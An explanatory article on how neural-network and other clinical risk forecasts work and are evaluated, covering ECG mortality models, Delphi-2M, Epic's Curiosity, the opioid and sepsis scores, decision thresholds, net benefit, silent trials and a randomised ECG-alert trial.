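# Neural network forecasts in clinical decision support: how clinicians act on them and whether explanations help

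## What does a neural network forecast tell a clinician?

Clinical decision support is software that gives doctors and nurses information about a patient when they have a decision to make. Some systems warn of drug interactions or list overdue tests. Others use a statistical model to forecast, from the patient's hospital records, how likely the patient is to die, deteriorate or develop a disease within a stated time. Hospitals use these forecasts to decide which patients to test or treat, and in what order to see them. A neural network is one kind of model that can make such forecasts, and its calculations are much harder to follow than those of the simple risk scores doctors have long used.

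Every forecast has a horizon, the period it covers. "An 8% risk of death" is incomplete without one, since it could mean death within 24 hours, 90 days or ten years. The horizon largely determines what a clinician can do with the forecast. A nurse can respond to a high 24-hour risk by checking the patient more often, while a doctor can use a ten-year risk of heart attack when discussing smoking and blood pressure with a patient.

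A forecast estimates what a patient may develop later, whereas a diagnosis is a judgement about what the patient has now. A cuff reading, for example, shows whether a patient has high blood pressure today. *Artificial intelligence−enhanced electrocardiography for hypertension* presents AIRE-HTN, a neural network that estimates who will develop high blood pressure later from a single electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A high AIRE-HTN score and a normal cuff reading on the same day can both be correct.

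A forecast gives the probability of a bad outcome, not how much a treatment would change that outcome for a particular patient. A clinician needs both to recommend a treatment. The probability also reflects the care that earlier patients received, so a low risk may mean that the usual treatment works well. In that case, the low risk is not a reason to withhold it.

Researchers judge forecasts on discrimination and calibration, which are easy to confuse. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who will have the event above those who will not. It is usually measured by the c-statistic, which many papers call the AUC. This is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who goes on to have the event than to one who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is whether events happen as often as forecast. If a model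 is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk have the event. Dividing all of that model's forecasts by ten would make them far too low but leave its discrimination unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order.

A model that ranks patients well by risk can still leave much uncertain about an individual patient. The network in *Prognostic Significance of AI-Enhanced ECG for Emergency Department Patients* had a c-statistic of 0.786 for death within 90 days, but its positive predictive value was 2.1%, so about 98 of every 100 patients it flagged were still alive at the end of the period. Because deaths were rare in that population, a flag raised a patient's estimated risk from very small to small, which is informative but far from a prediction of death. Such a risk describes the group of patients whose recorded data resemble this patient's. Another model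 with other data would put the same patient in a different group and could give a different risk, and both models could be well calibrated.

### From an ECG to a risk

A standard ECG records voltage from twelve angles, called leads, usually for ten seconds. A machine that samples each lead 500 times a second stores the recording as 60,000 numbers, which are the network's input.

The first layer of a typical ECG network takes a short stretch of the tracing, multiplies each voltage by a weight, adds up the results and replaces any negative total with zero. It repeats this calculation with the same weights at each position along the tracing. The total is large wherever the tracing has the shape those weights match, such as a steep upstroke or a shallow dip. A layer contains many such sets of weights. The next layer does the same arithmetic on the first layer's totals, so it responds to combinations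 of shapes over a longer stretch, and further layers repeat the process. The last layer combines the results into a single number, z, which the formula 1/(1 + e^−z) converts to a probability between 0 and 1.

The weights start out random. A computer runs the network on recordings from past patients whose outcomes are known, measures how far the forecasts were from those outcomes, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many thousands of rounds the forecasts stop improving, and the developers stop changing the weights and test the network on patients whose recordings were not used in training.

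*ECG-surv* describes a deep network (one with many layers) that forecasts time to death within a year from a 12-lead ECG. The network can also learn from censored records, which belong to patients whose date of death is unknown because they moved away or were still alive when the study ended. It outperformed conventional statistical models that used either standard ECG measurements or the Framingham risk factors, a long-established list for heart disease. In *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Serial Electrocardiograms for Prediction of All-Cause Mortality in Secondary Care*, Tsaban, Harari and colleagues (2026) set out to test whether a series of ECGs gives a better one-year forecast of death than a single ECG.

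*Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for predicting mortality and major adverse cardiovascular events*, a systematic review of 13 studies, found c-statistics from 0.707 to 0.894 for short-term mortality. The c-statistic measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. The lowest value came from surgical patients over 30 days and the highest from a general hospital population over one year, so the range partly reflects how hard each population is to rank. In one of the reviewed studies, Raghunath and colleagues used more than 2.3 million ECGs and could forecast one-year mortality even among patients whose ECG a physician had read as normal. The tracing therefore carries prognostic information that the standard reading leaves out, but the network's weights do little to show what that information is.

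A comparison with logistic regression, which many older risk scores use, shows why. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a regression computes z as −7, plus 0.06 for each year of age, plus 0.9 if the patient has had a heart attack. A 70-year-old with a previous heart attack gets z = −1.9 and a risk of 13%; without the heart attack, the risk would be just under 6%. The 0.9 is easy to interpret because it corresponds to one named fact about the patient and multiplies the odds by about 2.5 whatever the patient's age.

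The ECG network's weights fully specify its calculation, but they give a cardiologist nothing to agree or disagree with. A weight in the first layer applies to the voltage at one position in a sliding window, and a weight in a later layer connects one unnamed subtotal to another. A weight's effect also depends on the rest of the tracing, because a subtotal drops out of the sum when it falls below zero. The weights aren't unique either, since swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, reorders the numbers in the file without changing any forecast.

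One common response is to add an explanation, which is information shown with a forecast to say why the model gave it. *ECG-surv* uses maps that highlight influential parts of the tracing, and these highlighted the region around the P wave, the small bump produced by the heart's upper chambers. It is hard to tell, though, whether such a map reflects what the network computed. The other common response is to use an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its calculation, such as the three-term regression above.

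Both responses are supposed to help clinicians notice mistaken forecasts and so prevent overreliance, which means following a model's output when it is wrong. Researchers often measure overreliance in vignette studies, where clinicians make decisions about written or recorded cases rather than real patients, because no hospital would knowingly use false forecasts in patient care.

### Delphi-2M: a medical history as a sequence

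A medical record is a list of events of any length, at irregular dates, so it needs a different network design from an ECG, which is a block of numbers of fixed size. The transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, handles sequences. Given the words so far, it estimates which word comes next. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) adapted GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate which disease comes next. Their model, Delphi-2M, covers more than 1,000 diagnoses at once. They trained it on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a British research cohort of about half a million volunteers.

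Delphi-2M first turns events into tokens, the units a transformer works on. Each diagnosis becomes a token the first time it occurs, recorded under its top-level ICD-10 code (the international disease classification) with the person's age in days. For example, a history might record female sex at birth, asthma at 31, type 2 diabetes at 54 and a heart attack at 61. Body mass index, smoking and alcohol intake are also tokens, though the model does not forecast them. Because a transformer produces a new forecast only where there is a token, Shmatko and colleagues scattered "no event" tokens through each history, one every five years on average. Without them, a healthy person's forecast at 50 might still be based on an entry made at 30.

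The network converts each token into a list of 120 numbers and adds a code for the person's age, where a language model would add the word's position in the sentence. In each of twelve attention layers, the network updates its representation of an event with information from earlier events, using weights it computes separately for each history. A mask blocks anything that happened later or at the same moment, so the model cannot use the events it has to forecast.

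Delphi-2M outputs a daily rate, λ, for every disease and for death. Shmatko and colleagues treat these as competing risks, so the expected wait in days until the next event of any kind is one divided by the sum of the rates, and the probability that a given disease comes next is its rate divided by that sum. The probability of a given disease within a year is 1 − exp(−365.25 × λ), assuming the rate stays constant over that year. According to *AI model predicts disease risks decades in advance*, a release from the German cancer research centre (DKFZ), where part of the team works, Delphi-2M gives men aged 60 to 65 heart attack risks of between 4 and about 100 per 10,000 a year, which correspond to daily rates of roughly 1 to 27 in a million.

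The same rates can be used to simulate a patient's future. The computer draws a random waiting time for each disease, picks the disease with the shortest time, adds it to the history at the corresponding age and runs the model again on the longer history. Repeating these steps produces one possible future, and a second simulation from the same starting point produces another.

Shmatko and colleagues checked these futures by simulating one for each of more than 63,000 participants from the age of 60. Across the whole group, simulated disease rates at ages 70 to 75 were close to the real ones. The simulations were much less accurate for individuals. About 17% of the simulated diagnoses in the first year were correct, falling to under 14% after 20 years, compared with 12% to 13% for a method that used only age and sex. A clinician who read a single simulated future as a patient's prognosis would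 be wrong about most of it. The method is useful for calculating the share of simulated futures in which an event occurs.

Accuracy depends on the horizon and on where the patients come from, as these averages across diseases show.

| Test of Delphi-2M | People | Average c-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Next diagnosis | UK Biobank, held out from training | 0.76 |
| Diagnosis at least ten years after the last data used | UK Biobank, held out from training | 0.70 |
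| One year of diagnoses, after a one-year gap | UK Biobank | 0.69 |
| One year of diagnoses, after a one-year gap | Denmark, 1.93 million people | 0.67 |

The first two rows and the last two come from different test designs, so 0.70 and 0.69 can't be compared directly. In the first design, Shmatko and colleagues compared people of the same sex and similar age. The figures are therefore more impressive than they look, because ranking an 80-year-old above a 50-year-old doesn't raise the score. But the 0.76 includes diagnoses that were already imminent. A new code often follows within weeks of an acute illness, or refines an earlier and vaguer code, and in those cases the forecast is close to being a delayed diagnosis. The ten-year figure better reflects how well the model predicts future illness. The Danish test used the model trained on British data without retraining it, on records that had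 no information on smoking, alcohol or body weight. Performance fell only slightly, which is good evidence that most of what the model learned is not specific to one country.

Delphi-2M makes more than 1,000 forecasts from one history, but its accuracy varied widely between diseases. For death, the c-statistic was 0.97 in the next-event test. For asthma and arthrosis, the forecasts were barely different from those based on age and sex alone. DKFZ describes the model as less reliable for infections, which depend on chance encounters, and for very rare diseases. Delphi-2M did about as well as established risk scores for cardiovascular disease and dementia, and better than those for death. For diabetes, it did worse than a single blood test, HbA1c, which measures average blood sugar over recent months.

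Calibration was good in UK Biobank, with forecast rates close to observed ones in each five-year age band. But some of the patterns the model learned come from how UK Biobank collected its data rather than from disease. Hospital records were missing for some participants. Delphi-2M forecasts rates about ten times higher for diseases that only hospitals record if a person's history includes any hospital record, and eight times higher for septicaemia (blood poisoning). This is partly because people who have been in hospital are sicker, and partly because a person with no linked hospital data can never have a hospital diagnosis recorded. Moritz Gerstung, the senior researcher, says in Helmholtz's *AI predicts disease risk* that the model treats dying before 40 as practically impossible, because volunteers had to be alive to join between the ages of 40 and 70. UK Biobank's volunteers are also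 whiter, richer and better educated than the British population, and too few have reached their eighties for the model to be reliable at that age. Degui Zhi, a bioinformatics researcher outside the team, notes in Scientific American's *New AI Tool Predicts Which of 1,000 Diseases Someone May Develop* that the data hold only the first occurrence of each disease, so the model can't distinguish a third heart attack from a first.

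Shmatko and colleagues warn against treating the links between diseases as causes that a doctor could act on to change a patient's future. They think models of this kind could supplement existing diagnostic practice, not replace it. DKFZ states that Delphi-2M is not ready for clinical use. Gerstung wants studies that follow patients forward in time, and would ideally retrain the model on German data before using it in Germany. Co-author Tom Fitzgerald told Diagnostics World News (2025) that the necessary testing might take another five years.

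### Curiosity: the same idea inside the record software

The American company Epic is much closer to putting such a model in front of clinicians, because it makes the software they already use. Its hospital customers pool de-identified patient records in a database called Cosmos. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained a family of transformers on the records of 118 million of these patients, which contain 115 billion medical events. The paper calls the models Comet, but Epic has since renamed them Curiosity. The largest has a billion weights, more than 400 times as many as Delphi-2M.

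Besides diagnoses, Curiosity also takes in laboratory results, medication orders, procedures and types of visit, but not doctors' notes, images or vital signs. It records a blood test as two tokens, one for the test and one for which tenth of the usual range of results the value falls in, so it misses small but meaningful changes within a tenth. It also uses tokens to record the passage of time, in steps from "1–5 minutes" up to six months, whereas Delphi-2M calculates a rate.

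Curiosity's risk estimates come entirely from simulation. The model generates possible timelines for a patient, and the forecast is the share of them in which the event occurs before the horizon. If a stroke appears in 3 of 60 simulated two-year timelines, the two-year risk is 5%. This method is easy to grasp, but its estimates are coarse. With 60 timelines, the smallest risk above zero is 1.7%, and an estimate of 5% has a random error of almost three percentage points either way. Some timelines also stop before the horizon. Waxler and colleagues' general formula drops those in which the event has not yet happened and keeps those in which it has, which can push the estimate up if many stop short. Running more timelines reduces the random error but takes proportionally more computing. In their tests, accuracy kept rising up to about 64 timelines.

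Waxler and colleagues compared the Curiosity models on 78 tasks with the best of several models built specifically for each task. Epic's *Comet a new medical intelligence for clinical and operational insights* reports that Curiosity won on a majority of them. For readmission within 30 days of leaving hospital, its c-statistic was 0.770, against 0.717 for the best task-specific model. For outcomes in patients starting or changing treatment for high cholesterol, it lost to the task-specific models on every diagnosis, and the researchers could not explain why. For new disease within two years, it had the better c-statistic on only one of six tasks, but it led on all six by a measure that gives more weight to finding rare cases among the patients ranked highest. The c-statistic matters more if a clinic wants to rank all its patients by risk, and the other measure matters more if it wants to find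 the few who will develop the disease.

*Post-ED Trajectory Prediction in Abdominal Pain with a Generative Medical Event Model* (2026) evaluated forecasts for 3,000 adults whom emergency departments had sent home after abdominal pain. About 4% returned within 30 days and needed admission. In predicting which patients would do so, the generative model, Curiosity, reached a c-statistic of 0.83, against 0.70 for a conventional model. Curiosity also picked the right course of events out of 36 possibilities for 45.9% of patients, only slightly more than the conventional model's 41.0%.

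These results are strong on paper, but they all come from looking back at care that had already taken place. The test patients were not in the training data, but they came from the same database. Most of the team behind the 78 evaluations works for Epic. Waxler and colleagues did not check accuracy or calibration within particular groups of patients, and they leave to future work "what if" questions, such as what would happen if a patient started a drug today. They cite an earlier review by Wornow and colleagues of more than 80 models trained on health records. Many of those models had been trained on narrow sources, such as a single hospital, and evaluated with tests whose results might not carry over to patient care.

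Clinicians could be using Curiosity at the bedside within months if Epic keeps to its schedule. The company opened it to researchers in February 2026, according to Epic's *A Discussion About Curiosity* (2026). Fierce Healthcare reported in *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026) that, by August, 20 healthcare organisations were working to validate it and Epic planned to release it as part of its record software in March 2027. Epic promises that each use will be evaluated before it enters daily work.

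### What hospitals run today

Many forecasts now used in hospitals come from regression or tree models rather than neural networks. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the heart rate is above 110. Gradient boosting builds hundreds or thousands of small trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones, and adds up their outputs. Waxler and colleagues describe the method as widely used for structured data, which is data stored in coded fields and tables.

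The boosted trees also generally did better, with less computing, than a transformer trained from scratch for a single task. This suggests that Curiosity's advantage comes more from its training on 118 million histories than from the transformer design. A model that isn't a neural network can still be hard for a clinician to follow. A short regression can fit on a card, but a sum over a thousand trees is nearly as opaque as a network. Much of the evidence on how patients fare when clinicians act on forecasts comes from these simpler, non-neural models.

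## When is a risk score good enough, and high enough, to act on?

To act on a forecast, a hospital has to turn a probability into a yes or no. It sets a threshold, the risk at or above which the software raises an alert or a doctor offers a test or treatment. Two percentages describe how well a threshold separates patients. Sensitivity is the share flagged among patients who have the event, and positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have it. A model can do badly on both and still have a good c-statistic.

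Epic's Opioid Risk Score, for example, is a machine learning model that forecasts whether a primary care patient will overdose on opioids or be diagnosed with opioid use disorder (addiction to drugs such as heroin or oxycodone) within 12 months. *External Validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model* (Hooker, Rossom and colleagues, 2026) compared the score with what happened to about 705,000 patients in three American health systems. None had the diagnosis at the start.

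| | Event within 12 months | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 185 | 2,480 | 2,665 |
| Not flagged | 2,177 | 699,926 | 702,103 |
| Total | 2,362 | 702,406 | 704,768 |

(The published counts add up to four more than the stated number of patients, which makes no difference to the results.)

The score flagged only 185 of the 2,362 patients who had an event, a sensitivity of 7.8%. It flagged 2,665 patients in total, so its positive predictive value was 6.9%, and a clinic would have to assess about 14 flagged patients to find one who would have an event. Yet the c-statistic was 0.815, which Hooker and colleagues call excellent.

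These figures are compatible because the c-statistic does not depend on the threshold. Only 0.4% of patients reached the cut-off for high risk, and a patient can rank well above average and still fall below it. The false alarms occurred because the event is rare, as in the ECG forecasts of death within 90 days. Only about one patient in 300 had the event, so most flagged patients did not have it, even though their risk was roughly 21 times the average.

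A lower cut-off would find more of the missed patients, but it would normally add false alarms faster than true ones. According to Filter's *Primary Care "Opioid Risk Scores" Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk*, the score's design already allowed for nine false alarms in every ten flags. Stephanie Hooker, who led the validation, told Filter that this is too many for clinical practice. Whether it is too many depends on what a doctor does after seeing the flag.

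### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose that acting on a patient who would otherwise have the event does an amount of good, B. This is also the harm of missing that patient. Acting on a patient who would never have had the event does an amount of harm, H. For a patient with risk p, the expected good from acting is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. Acting is just worthwhile at the risk pt where these are equal:

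pt/(1 − pt) = H/B, which rearranges to pt = H/(H + B).

If missing a case is 19 times as bad as acting needlessly, the threshold pt is 1/20, or 5%. If it is nine times as bad, pt is 10%. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* applies the same arithmetic to cell samples that might be cancerous. There, a 5% threshold for sending a sample to an expert implies that a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, while a 30% threshold implies that it is only about 2.3 times as bad.

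The model can't supply B or H, because both depend on the action, and B also depends on how well the action works. A doctor who responds to an opioid flag with a conversation and a prescription for naloxone, which reverses overdoses, does little harm if the flag is false, so a low threshold makes sense. Refusing painkillers can do more harm. Lynn Webster, a pain specialist whom Anson interviewed for *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has 'Too Many False Alarms'*, warns that overestimated risk can lead doctors to force dose cuts on patients or abandon them, which could itself make an overdose more likely. One score may therefore need a different threshold for each action.

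Developers often choose thresholds without any of this reasoning. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside system that combines several models to forecast deterioration within 12 hours. Its developers had fixed the threshold at 0.72, supposedly the value that maximised F1, a single figure combining sensitivity and positive predictive value. Deterioration followed only 4.4% of the periods they tested, so a patient's risk rarely got that high. They report that only 621 of 160,748 periods reached the threshold, and that the system caught 12.9% of the hospital stays in which a patient deteriorated.

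F1 is a poor guide even when developers calculate it correctly. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) assesses 32 measures against two requirements and finds that only F1 fails both. The first is that a model should get the best expected score when its probabilities are correct. The second is that the measure should either be purely statistical or properly account for the consequences of false positives and false negatives.

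### Net benefit

Net benefit puts true and false alarms on one scale. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* gives the formula as

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × pt/(1 − pt),

where TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and n the number of patients assessed. The last term is H/B from the derivation above, so it converts each false positive into the fraction of a true positive that it cancels out.

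Suppose a clinic uses the opioid score's published cut-off as a fixed rule, acting on the 2,665 flagged patients and nobody else. At a pt of 5%, each false positive cancels 1/19 of a true positive, so the 2,480 false positives cancel about 131 of the 185 true positives, leaving 54 or 55. Dividing by 704,768 gives a net benefit of +0.00008, equivalent to finding about 8 patients per 100,000 with no false alarms. At a pt of 10%, each false positive cancels 1/9 of a true positive, for a total of about 276. The net benefit is then −0.00013, so the clinic would do better to ignore the score.

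The sign changes at 6.9%, the positive predictive value, because this is the average risk of the flagged group. Acting on the whole group is worthwhile only if that average is above pt.

The score's positive net benefit shows only that using it is better than acting on nobody, which has a net benefit of zero, or on everybody, which has a net benefit of −0.049 at a pt of 5%. The score achieves only about 2% of the net benefit of a perfect forecast, because it finds so few of the patients who need help. The calculation also leaves out the cost of running the system, and it includes the time staff spend on false alarms only if the clinic counted that time in H.

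Researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of pt values, moving the model's cut-off along with pt. This plot is called a decision curve, and the method dates from 2006. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) suggest reading the vertical axis as "benefit" and the horizontal axis as "preference", since a clinician who worries more about missed cases will choose a lower pt. They recommend the model with the highest benefit across the range of reasonable preferences. The fixed opioid rule fails that test if reasonable doctors would choose pt values from 5% to 10%.

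### When the scores are wrong or out of date

Moving a cut-off along with pt works only if the model is well calibrated. Suppose a clinic's pt is 5% and the model gives a 2% risk to patients of whom 6% will have the event. The clinic will not act for any of them, although acting would have been worthwhile. Hooker and colleagues found a fault of this kind in the opioid score, which was poorly calibrated and gave too low a risk to patients who had events. If a model ranks patients well, a hospital can recalibrate it by replacing each score with the event rate among its own patients who had that score.

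Calibration can also get worse over time, a problem called drift, because patients, treatments and record-keeping change while the model stays the same. Nicole Fitzgerald, a Columbia University researcher who studies emerging drug trends, pointed out to Filter that the opioid score was trained on data from 2015 to 2018. The opioids people take and how they take them have changed greatly since then.

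Even a well-calibrated model can flag more patients than staff can handle. Researchers often express the alert burden, the number of alerts staff have to handle, as the number of alerts or patients to check for each true case. Alert fatigue happens when so many alerts are false that staff stop paying attention to all of them, including the true ones. The best-documented example is a sepsis model.

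### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's extreme response to an infection. It is a leading cause of death in hospitals, and early antibiotics improve survival, so an accurate warning a few hours ahead could be very useful. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model was a penalised logistic regression, which is the simple formula described earlier with its weights kept small, and it rescored each patient every 15 minutes.

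In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The c-statistic was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold the researchers tested, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Sepsis occurred in 12% of the stays with alerts. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not already given timely antibiotics.

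Much of the gap arose because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis and its onset differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model developed this way learns to forecast which cases clinicians will recognise and when. Singh's team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened.

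The alert burden had already changed quickly at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, but the total number of alerts also rose by 43% despite 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained about the number. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been false, or correct but more than staff could handle.

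A later study found that the first model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Another study, of 77,000 inpatients, described in the university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), found that the model looked accurate largely because it used data from tests and treatments that doctors order once they suspect sepsis. When the researchers kept only the scores from before treatment began, the c-statistic fell from 0.62 to 0.47, no better than chance.

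Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version. Three evaluations in 2026 allow a rough comparison with the first version, because each includes a threshold that caught about 60% of cases.

| Evaluation | Version | c-statistic per stay | Cases flagged | Positive predictive value |
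|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | First | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems, 2026 | Second, adjusted locally | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Mass General Brigham, 2026 | Second, trained locally | 0.89 | 60% | 20% |
| Tufts Medicine, 2026 | Second, not adjusted | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions of Epic's model on the same patients, using 227,091 hospital encounters at the four health systems. The second version did better at every site and every threshold, and it gave a median warning of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first acted on a suspicion of sepsis. This is good evidence that Epic fixed much of what was wrong with the first version.

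The 60% makes the model look better than it is, though. The second version is unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count, so Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded anyone who developed sepsis before then. Those patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), the Tufts study, examines another problem with the per-stay c-statistic. A patient in hospital for a week gets hundreds of scores, and a per-stay analysis keeps only one. Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This method ignores false alarms in the days before sepsis began, and patients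 without sepsis mostly go home within hours, which leaves little time for a false alarm.

When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked hour by hour whether each score was followed by sepsis within eight hours, the c-statistic fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Other evaluations that counted individual scores found higher c-statistics, such as 0.84 at Mass General Brigham with the same eight-hour window. Local training probably accounts for some of the difference. The Tufts method was also stricter because it compared patients at the same point in their stay, so giving higher scores to new arrivals, who are the most likely to develop sepsis, did not raise the c-statistic.

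Hospitals often reduce alerts by muting further ones on a patient for some hours. Muting for eight hours substantially reduced alerts in Wong, Currey and colleagues' simulation, but most of the rest were false. In the Tufts data, the same muting lowered the hour-by-hour c-statistic to 0.53, barely better than chance, probably because early false alarms silenced later, correct ones.

TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports a pooled analysis of 22 studies of Epic's models, in which the sepsis model's average c-statistic was 0.65. Epic replied that most of those studies had tested its first-generation models. The 2026 evaluations support that reply for sepsis, but a different kind of study is needed to show whether patients live longer when nurses and doctors receive the alerts.

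### Testing a model locally

In a study by Wong, Currey and colleagues, the score threshold that identified 60% of cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another. A hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could get several times more alerts than it needs, or hardly any. A hospital can find its own threshold by running a silent trial, in which the model scores real patients as they arrive but the clinicians treating them don't see the scores.

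Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the Boston area, ran a silent trial of the second sepsis model before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The team trained the model on about 250,000 local encounters from early 2023. From March to August 2024, it scored every adult in nine hospitals every 15 minutes, covering 198,494 encounters, and the software stored the scores without displaying them. The team did not change the model during the trial, and they reviewed 35 patient records to check that their computer queries identified sepsis correctly.

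Hiding the scores matters because alerts change the outcomes used to judge them. Researchers commonly count a patient as having sepsis if, among other signs, a doctor orders cultures and antibiotics, so a false alert that prompts those orders can be counted as correct. With other outcomes, a useful alert can be counted as wrong. If an alert leads a nurse to prevent a cardiac arrest, it is recorded as a false alarm. Wong, Currey and colleagues could not avoid the problem because their hospitals already relied on sepsis alerts and could not turn them off for a study. But sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch to the second version, which suggests that any bias was small.

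The result of a silent trial also depends on how the event is defined. Dutta and colleagues counted 5,832 sepsis cases by one standard definition, 3,881 by another and 2,366 by a third, and the c-statistic ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. They also tested whether the model detected sepsis before doctors suspected it. Excluding scores recorded after the first order for cultures or antibiotics made little difference, which was a clear improvement on the first version of the model. Excluding scores recorded after the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis, lowered the c-statistic from 0.89 to 0.75.

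The next step is to repeat the analysis in subgroups. At Mass General Brigham, the c-statistics were similar across racial and ethnic groups, between 0.88 and 0.92, though one group had only 36 cases, too few to be sure. The c-statistic varied more between clinical settings. Two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home. Only 0.3% of them had sepsis, and they are easy to rank below the seriously ill. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the c-statistic was 0.75. At Tufts, the same threshold caught 62% of sepsis cases overall, but 67% in patients over 69 and only 35% in those under 34.

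With these results, a hospital can match the threshold to its staff. A score of 9 at Mass General Brigham would have caught 82% of cases and flagged 21% of encounters. That works out at about 250 patients a day, or 28 per hospital, of whom three would develop sepsis. If the nurses can check only ten patients a day, the hospital has to raise the threshold, hire more nurses or limit the alerts to certain wards. Spare capacity, on the other hand, is no reason to set the threshold below pt, because acting on those patients would do more harm than good on average. (Choosing the patients at highest risk also isn't the same as choosing those whom the nurses can help most.)

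Whether a score is good enough to act on also depends on the action. Dutta and colleagues found a net benefit only at low threshold probabilities (pt), where a false alarm does little harm. No threshold gave a positive predictive value above 50%, and a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. This evidence may justify an extra check by a nurse, but starting antibiotics based on the score alone is much harder to defend.

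Monitoring has to continue once the alerts are live. Dutta and colleagues recalculated the c-statistic every week and saw no drift, but they covered less than six months. The number of alerts per day is the quickest thing to watch, because accuracy takes time to measure and is harder to interpret once clinicians are responding to the alerts. A sudden rise is a reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove that the model has become less accurate. Somebody also needs the authority to turn the alerts off, as Michigan did within about four weeks of admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

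## Do forecasts of death and deterioration improve patients' outcomes?

A silent trial can show that a model ranks patients well, but not that patients benefit, because nobody acts on the scores. To find out whether patients benefit, researchers have to compare patients whose clinicians receive the forecasts with similar patients whose clinicians don't. Random assignment is the surest way to make the groups similar.

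Few researchers have tested whether these forecasts improve patients' outcomes. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, looked for studies in which clinicians used a learned model while treating adults in general medicine. They found only nine with a comparison group by the end of May 2026. Care usually became faster or more thorough. In one randomised trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, a machine learning system flagged the patient and automatically notified a pharmacist. Patients got antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days against 22.5). The evidence on deaths is weaker. Four of the nine studies reported fewer deaths, and only one of those was a randomised trial.

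### Warnings from an ECG

That trial took place in Taiwan and tested a deep neural network that forecasts death from an ECG (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*). It involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. Physicians in the alert group received the network's report, plus a warning message if the patient's risk was high. The warning threshold was the 95th percentile of risk in a broader population, and about 10% of emergency and hospital patients exceeded it because they were sicker than that population.

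Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which two groups die over time, was 0.83, so the death rate was 17% lower with the alerts. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.70 to 0.99, so the true reduction could be as large as 30% or close to zero. Among patients with high-risk ECGs, the hazard ratio was 0.69, with an interval of 0.53 to 0.90. This result supports a real effect, because Lin and colleagues had planned the analysis in advance and a real effect ought to be concentrated in the patients who triggered warnings.

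It is much less clear what the physicians did to save lives. High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care than those in the control group. But the warning gave the risk of death but not its likely cause, and control patients with high scores died of sepsis and cancer as well as heart attacks. The most striking difference was in cardiac deaths, which occurred in 2.4% of high-risk patients in the control group and 0.2% in the alert group. Perhaps physicians who get a warning from an ECG check the heart first. These percentages represent few deaths, though. If about a tenth of the patients were high-risk, there were roughly 19 cardiac deaths among them in the control group and one or two in the alert group.

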